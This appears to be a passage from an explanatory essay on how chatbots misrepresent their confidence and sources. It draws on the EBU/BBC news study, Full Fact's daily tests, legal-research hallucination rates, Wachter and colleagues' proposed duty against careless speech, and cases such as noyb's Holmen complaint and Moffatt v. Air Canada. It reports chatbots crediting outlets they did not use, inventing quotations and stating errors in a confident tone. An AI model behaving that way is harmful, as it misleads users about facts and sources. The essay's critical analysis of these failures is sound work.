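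The readers are needed because words that express doubt have no fixed meaning. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to that sentence, what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people judge the accuracy of a model's answers. Participants read the answers with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. With the model's usual explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants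 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Asking a model how sure it is doesn't necessarily help users judge its answer. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that when they prompted models to express confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. People also relied heavily on answers with no expression of certainty, which suggests that they read a plain statement as a confident one.

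Testers can also look for overconfidence by repeating a question and seeing whether the answer changes, which doesn't require anyone to rate the wording. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact did this in 2026 for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The transparency score includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty.

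TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Many of their answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods about the most sensitive political subjects. But some answers changed from day to day. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, though Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

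In another case, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, a number that no official source gave. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals, so the figure wrongly included arrivals on 1 August. The subtraction is correct, but Gemini gave only the result, which made it look like an official statistic. A reader could have spotted the mistake if the answer had shown the calculation.

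Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that answers came in the same confident tone whether they were correct, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. This is enough to establish misrepresentation for the football question, because if a chatbot says 2022 on Sunday and 2025 on Monday with equal confidence, its confidence in at least one answer was unjustified. But the method can't detect a model that is wrong in the same way every day, and 22 questions are too few to estimate how often the tone of an answer doesn't match its accuracy.

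### Sources: news answers and their citations

The largest test of how chatbots use sources comes from the news organisations they cite. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

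Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. At least 11% of all answers (31% minus 20%) therefore had a significant sourcing problem but no significant inaccuracy, and a test of accuracy alone would have passed them.

The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18 and 22% of answers. Their rates of significant sourcing issues varied much more, at 15% for Copilot and Perplexity, 24% for ChatGPT and 72% for Gemini.

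Only some of these sourcing problems are misrepresentations. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no link to any specific page, so readers couldn't check the information but weren't misled about its source. A worse fault was crediting a broadcaster without linking to it, or while linking to someone else. Gemini did this in 54% of its answers, and no other assistant did it in more than 4%. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires started, Gemini introduced its list of causes with "according to CBC News", but none of its five links led to CBC.

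The wording of the questions may have encouraged these false credits. Each question began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini named the requested source without using it. The same questions without the request might produce fewer false credits. Still, a user who asks for a particular source should be able to trust an answer that credits it.

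All four assistants had problems with citation support, meaning whether the cited page backs the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle wrote of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't contain the information it gives. Of 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. When asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity invented two quotations. It also reworded a third, from the head of the trade union, but kept it in quotation marks. The reworded version keeps most of her meaning, so checking only the facts might not catch the change.

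The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work, and their own journalists rated the answers. Borderline ratings therefore call for caution, but anyone can confirm that a link doesn't lead to CBC. The products have also changed since the test. Between the BBC's first test in December 2024 and this one, the share of answers it rated as having a significant issue had already fallen from 51% to 37%, although the two rounds used different versions of the products.

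*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW's page on the project, reports that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU still relied on the 2025 figures when it called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

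In a newer test, the startup Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors. If that is right, readers who judge an answer by its references will often trust the wrong answers. But the startup graded the answers with its own AI model, and longer, better-referenced answers may contain more errors simply because they make more claims.

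Forum AI also marked chatbots down for their choice of sources. In 35% of answers on foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT. This is a different fault from citing a source that doesn't support the claim. RT may have published exactly what the chatbot reports, in which case the citation is accurate and shows the reader where the claim comes from.

Few readers open the sources a chatbot cites, so most unsupported citations go unchecked. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports a Reuters Institute survey in which only 4% of people said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines.

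### False law and unsupported law

Lawyers have to check their sources because a court will check them too. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study led from Stanford University, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested research tools that search a legal database before answering. They wrote over 200 questions and registered them before the test so that they couldn't later choose questions to suit a result. Some questions contained a false premise. One was why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage in the United States, when she had joined the majority.

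The study rated each answer as correct or incorrect about the law, and also rated its citations. An answer was "grounded" if it cited a source that supported it, "misgrounded" if the source it cited did not support it, and "ungrounded" if it had no citation for its main claims. Incorrect or misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations, so a correct statement of the law with the wrong case attached was a hallucination. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete.

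This definition is sensible for lawyers. If a barrister cites a case for a rule that the case doesn't contain, the argument may fail even if the rule exists. The wrong citation may also keep readers from noticing that a later court has limited the rule.

According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, had a hallucination rate of 43%. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research did better, at 33%, and Lexis+ AI better still, at 17%. A third legal tool, Ask Practical Law AI, also had a rate of about 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. Searching a database clearly helped, but at least one answer in six still contained errors. The versions tested date from May 2024, so their makers may have reduced these rates since.

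The headline rates combine the two faults that the definitions separate, but a law firm would need a separate rate for each to know what to check. A trainee can catch misgrounded answers by reading the cited cases. To catch false statements with genuine-looking support, perhaps from a case that a higher court has since overruled, the trainee also has to research what happened after the case.

### What the tests can't see

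You can tell whether a single answer misrepresents its source by checking whether the cited page contains the claim. Testing confidence requires a group of answers, because even a perfectly calibrated model will get about one in ten of its answers wrong when it reports 90% confidence. MASK can be used to judge a single statement, but only by treating the model's answer to a neutral prompt as its belief. The evidence that chatbots misrepresent their sources is therefore stronger than the evidence that they misrepresent their beliefs.

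All three tests can miss a misleading answer that contains nothing false. MASK counts only explicit falsehoods and excludes omissions by design, so the shop assistant that recommended a vacuum cleaner without mentioning that its filter type was unknown might pass. A citation check can also miss satire presented as fact. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity drew on a satirical column for the claim that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostile reactions. The column may well have supported the claim, but the answer didn't indicate that it was a joke. The EBU's journalists caught this because they also checked whether the answer separated opinion from fact.

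The tests are least able to detect a false impression of what the product is doing. The audit by Fogliato and colleagues covers one part of this, the false claim to have run a tool, but a product can also give a false impression without making a claim. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three in its answer. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. A reader who sees nine links will tend to think the answer draws on nine articles. Checking each claim against its citation would find nothing wrong with the irrelevant pages, because they exist and no sentence in the answer depends on them.

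Advertising adds to the impression. Magesh and colleagues point out that LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. A customer could easily take this to mean that the cited cases support the answers, but a company could defend the promise as the narrower claim that the cases exist. None of the three tests compares what customers understood with what the product does.

Surveys of trust don't show what people believe the system did, either. The BBC found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, but someone can trust a summary without knowing how the system made it. A better test would show people an answer as the product displays it and ask whether they think the system opened the linked pages, compared them, or checked the figures. The testers would then compare the replies with the system's records. They could also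 show half the participants the same answer without the six irrelevant links. If fewer of those people thought the system had read nine articles, the full list of links would have misled the others.

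## Careless speech and the proposed legal duty to tell the truth

A test showing that a chatbot states falsehoods or cites pages that don't support its claims does not by itself show that the company behind it has broken the law. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) looked for such a duty in European law. They found only scattered duties, most of which don't apply to companies such as OpenAI, and proposed a new one.

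### What counts as careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call the fault they want to reduce "careless speech". An answer is careless speech if it responds to a factual question, comes across as authoritative or objective, and has at least one of these faults:

- It contains false or invented statements.
- It relies on one viewpoint where there are several.
- It leaves out context that readers need.
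- It gives no sign of uncertainty, for example where the model had little to learn from.
- It gives no sources.
- It has references that are not the basis of the text.
- It summarises its sources inaccurately.

An answer can be careless speech even if every sentence in it is true, such as an introduction to philosophy that covers only Western philosophers. The definition of careless speech is probably too broad, because it also covers a chatbot saying "Paris is the capital of France" without giving a source.

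EU policy defines misinformation as false or misleading content that people share without meaning harm. Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive others or to gain money or power, and that may harm the public. Companies that offer chatbots don't normally intend to deceive, so careless speech is not disinformation. It is harder to distinguish from misinformation. Wachter and colleagues separate the two by how false the content is and how soon it does harm. EU rules on misinformation mainly cover subjects such as elections and the pandemic, whereas careless speech consists largely of small errors that only an expert would notice. A wrong date for Marlsea's library seems to fit the definitions of both careless speech and misinformation.

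They also distinguish careless speech from bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, which is speech indifferent to the truth. That term might suit a model straight after its first stage of training, but companies then train their models partly for accuracy. "Careless" implies some concern for truth, but not enough. This is easier to defend than a charge of total indifference, and it places responsibility on the provider, who can take care.

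### Why small errors might matter

Existing law deals with many of the serious harms that a false answer can do to one person, such as injury or a ruined reputation. Wachter and colleagues are more concerned with harm that builds up across a society, which they compare to environmental damage. Each error does little harm by itself, but people repeat it, publish it and use it to train later models.

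Uniformity makes this worse because people who ask the same chatbot may all get the same wrong date, and comparing answers would then not reveal the mistake. Tour guides who misremember the history of their towns will make different mistakes, so visitors who compare notes will notice. Models also favour what their training text repeats most often, so minority accounts of history may become harder to find.

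Wachter and colleagues offer three main pieces of evidence. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that generative models deteriorate when they repeatedly train on a mixture of real data and their own output. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote many of the articles on the Scots-language Wikipedia by looking up English words one at a time in a dictionary, and the errors lasted because few people read the articles. Programmers are also at risk when models repeatedly invent the same nonexistent software package, because an attacker can publish malicious code under that name.

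This evidence makes the harm plausible but doesn't measure it. The training experiments tested models, not people's knowledge. The Scots articles show that errors can survive in a trusted source, but a person wrote them without a language model. The danger from invented packages is real, but it is immediate rather than long-term. To show that chatbots degrade public knowledge, researchers would have to compare them with what people would have read instead. If a chatbot gets 3% of dates wrong and replaces websites that got 5% wrong, its readers may be better informed, unless its errors are harder to notice. Wachter and colleagues accept that no one can yet give a full account of the collective harm.

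### The gaps in existing law

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to make false statements. Truth becomes a legal question mainly when a statement harms someone else's rights, for example by damaging their reputation. The Charter mostly binds public bodies, so people can rarely use it directly against a company.

Some professions have a duty to be truthful. Journalists have to publish reliable information, advertisers must not mislead consumers, researchers must not fabricate results, and many national laws require archives to keep accurate records. A chatbot may do work from all these fields, but its provider doesn't belong to any of these professions. Users still have their own duties, so an advertiser who publishes false copy is liable even if a chatbot wrote it. Wachter and colleagues think lawmakers could most easily extend professional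 duties to specialised products, such as a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care. For general-purpose models, they consider the duties of archives and libraries a promising starting point, since people use chatbots to look things up.

They found that the EU's newer technology laws do little to address careless speech. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and to document and test the most powerful models, but it does not require the output to be true. Product liability covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not false beliefs. A proposed directive on AI liability would still have required claimants to prove damage of a kind that careless speech seldom causes, and the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The Digital Services Act mainly covers platforms that host other people's content, whereas a chatbot company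 produces its own. The Act may still apply when a search engine or social network builds in a language model.

The closest precedent they found is a German case about Google's autocomplete. When people typed in the name of the chairman of a food supplement company, Google suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology". The chairman sued and lost in two lower courts, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled in his favour. Google argued that the suggestions only reflected what other people had searched for, but the court held that users expect them to have some real connection with the name. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's answers. However, the court required Google to act only once it knew of a problem, and the case was about reputation, which most careless speech doesn't damage.

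### The proposed duty

Despite the title of their article, Wachter and colleagues propose a duty to minimise careless speech, not to guarantee the truth. It would fall on companies that provide general or specialised language models, or commercial products built with them.

These companies would have to bring their models closer to "ground truth", the facts or reliable sources that people can check an answer against. They would have to draw on a range of sources instead of relying on the most common claim, and report to public institutions and civil society on how they do so. On contentious subjects, they would have to consult local people. Wachter and colleagues see OpenAI's grants for "Democratic inputs to AI" as a good start, but they want the public to take part in decisions about training and about what a model may discuss, so that companies don't decide in private what counts as true.

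Under the proposal, no public or private body would be the sole judge of what is true. Wachter and colleagues borrow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that people should test claims through open discussion, in which everyone can object and nobody is coerced or deceived. This seems a good way to decide how a chatbot should describe a disputed war, but it won't establish when a library opened, which requires checking the archive. If most participants share a misconception, consultation could repeat the fault that Wachter and colleagues find in language models, treating the most common claim as true.

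Even if participants in a discussion have to give reasons rather than just vote, someone has to decide who takes part and which views to include. A chatbot shouldn't, for example, give equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism. The definition of careless speech largely avoids this problem because it calls for several viewpoints especially where a debate is well established, but the proposal contains no procedure for deciding when a debate is well established. A government that dislikes criticism could misuse the power to decide this. The European Court of Human Rights has generally declined to arbitrate historical truth, with exceptions such as Holocaust denial.

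Regulators could avoid much of this problem by starting with faults they can identify without ruling on disputed facts. They could require chatbots to cite sources that support their claims and to flag answers that are likely to be wrong.

### Whether a duty of accuracy could backfire

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* of an "accuracy paradox", in which people trust a system more and check it less as it becomes more accurate, so the remaining errors may do more damage. They also argue that regulators who focus on accuracy will overlook the gradual narrowing of the views people encounter and manipulation that involves no false statement.

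Greater trust can cancel out greater accuracy, depending on how much each increases. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and its users check half its answers, catching every error they check. They accept false answers to 10% of their questions. If the error rate falls to 15% but users check only a fifth of the answers, that figure rises to 12%. If the error rate falls to 2%, users are better off even if they stop checking altogether. The paradox is therefore a danger mainly when accuracy improves a little and trust rises a lot. Li and colleagues want regulators to consider uncertainty, plural views and users' independence as well as accuracy.

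The duty to minimise careless speech already covers uncertainty and plural views, so this objection applies better to a narrower duty of accuracy. But enforcement could narrow the duty. If a regulator fined companies for false statements but not for refusals, companies would be safest having their models refuse difficult questions. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that models that won't discuss violence against an ethnic group can help erase it from history.

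Companies would also need a way to show that they had complied, but the proposal doesn't include a measure. Test scores could be part of the evidence about false statements and unsupported references. Whether an answer represents enough viewpoints is much harder to score, because the tester first has to decide what a fair selection would be. Public reporting and consultation are easier to verify, but a company could do both conscientiously and still have a chatbot that produces careless speech.

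### Coeckelbergh on truth and democracy

*LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) describes five risks. People may believe false output. They may encounter so much of it that they can't tell what is true. They may hear only the views of their own group, or stop caring about truth. Models may also keep recycling old text and their own output, so that even true answers no longer reflect what citizens think and need.

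How much these risks matter depends on what democracy requires of citizens. For the economist Joseph Schumpeter, citizens only choose between competing leaders, which takes little knowledge. For Habermas and others, citizens also reason together about common problems, so they need some shared facts and a willingness to change their minds. Coeckelbergh worries about people's control over how they form and revise their beliefs, which he calls epistemic agency. A voter who accepts a chatbot's false summary of a party's tax policy without thinking to check it has lost some of that control. He also cites Hannah Arendt's warning that totalitarian rule depends on people who can no longer distinguish fact from fiction.

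His article describes risks without estimating how likely they are, and some of the predictions in this literature conflict. If chatbots keep people inside separate groups, the groups' beliefs should diverge, but if chatbots make knowledge more uniform, as Wachter and colleagues fear, beliefs should converge. Beliefs could diverge on some subjects and converge on others. The risk of recycled text seems smaller for chatbots that search current web pages, though a growing share of those pages may be machine-written.

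Coeckelbergh gives a good reason to protect uncertainty. Democracies always make decisions with incomplete knowledge, and a chatbot that makes every question look settled hides this from citizens. His remedies are regulation, further research, independent journalism and better civic education. An advantage of education is that nobody has to decide what a chatbot should say.

### Accuracy in data protection law

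The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already imposes a duty of accuracy on private companies, but only for personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay.

The Austrian campaign group noyb has used this rule against OpenAI twice. TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong birth date for noyb's founder, Max Schrems. The group says OpenAI told him the error was impossible to correct. noyb announced a complaint in Austria in April 2024, and the case later moved to Ireland, whose regulator is the lead authority for OpenAI in the EU.

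The other complaint is about a much worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint by noyb (2025), it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but his home town and the number of his sons were correct. noyb asked Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine.

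Journalists at The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. The full chat history isn't public, so earlier messages might have influenced the answer (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*).

It is also unclear what correcting a false statement would involve. TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint* reports that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after it began searching the web, but that noyb believes the false information is still in the system. A model generates its answers, so there may be no stored sentence to delete. OpenAI can stop ChatGPT from giving details about a person, but that may block true statements as well as false ones.

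Jansen reports in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that Ireland's Data Protection Commission was also handling the Holmen complaint in October 2026. The first question is whether an invented statement is personal data at all, and Jansen says this depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen looked like a news summary, so it should count as personal data on that test. A crime story requested by a user might not, even if it named Holmen.

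In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and those of British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI had failed to meet the accuracy requirements of their laws with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Quebec's regulator took part in the investigation but made no finding on accuracy.

*Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026) explains that answers have to be accurate enough for their purpose, not 100% accurate. A wedding speech, for example, needs less accuracy than an assessment of a job application. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on nine subjects, such as history and mathematics, but had never tested the general accuracy of its models' output about people. When the regulators asked for figures on this, OpenAI referred them to another organisation's study of how often models add false information when summarising a document. The regulators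 replied that summarising was a different task.

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings, but it had already retired both models and added web search. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI also introduced tests of factual answers about people for GPT-5 and began publishing its assessments. The federal commissioner considers the complaint conditionally resolved. The decision suggests that one way to enforce the duty Wachter and colleagues propose is to require companies to measure accuracy for the uses they allow and publish the results.

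### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The law of negligent misrepresentation protects people who lose something by trusting a careless statement. The best-known example involving a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, was not to accept applications after the journey. Moffatt bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto, applied for a refund within the week and didn't get it.

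To win, Moffatt had to prove five things, and the tribunal accepted all of them:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The chatbot's statement was inaccurate, as the airline's own page showed.
3. Air Canada had been negligent, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement, having no reason to think that one part of the website was less dependable than another.
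5. The reliance had cost money, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* has limited authority. Hedley (2024) described it as low-level and its analysis as rather superficial in a message to a mailing list for lawyers. On the same list, Kelvin Low asked whether terms in the airline's contract could have protected it against a consumer. The tribunal didn't have to decide this because Air Canada never produced the terms.

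The case is also easier than most, because a company was describing its own prices to a customer. If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT about the fare, a claim against OpenAI would probably have been harder to win. OpenAI wasn't selling the ticket, and it would have been less reasonable to rely on ChatGPT without checking the airline's website.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

Holmen's complaint under data protection law is that a company produced false information about him, so he doesn't have to show that anyone believed it. Moffatt's complaint was about losing money through reasonable trust. A warning can weaken a complaint like Moffatt's by making trust less reasonable, but the information about Holmen would still be false. Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, says in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* that "You can't just spread false information" and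 then add a small disclaimer.

The Canadian regulators gave warnings a larger role, because users need to know how accurate an answer is before deciding whether it is good enough for their purpose. But the regulators found ChatGPT's warning inadequate. It read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." and appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the page, away from the answer. GPT-3.5 gave no sources, and GPT-4 gave them only when it searched the web, so users often had no practical way to check an answer.

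Warnings helped OpenAI in a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. ChatGPT had told a journalist that someone had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. In 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the warnings and the journalist's own doubts meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the claim as fact.

Air Canada's link to the correct rules was better than a general warning, but it didn't satisfy the tribunal. The airline would have had a stronger defence if a notice beside the answer had said that the chatbot might be wrong about refunds and that the linked page was authoritative.

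If a chatbot gives the wrong opening date for Marlsea's library, neither law is likely to help. The date isn't information about a living person, and the visitor who believes it probably loses nothing.
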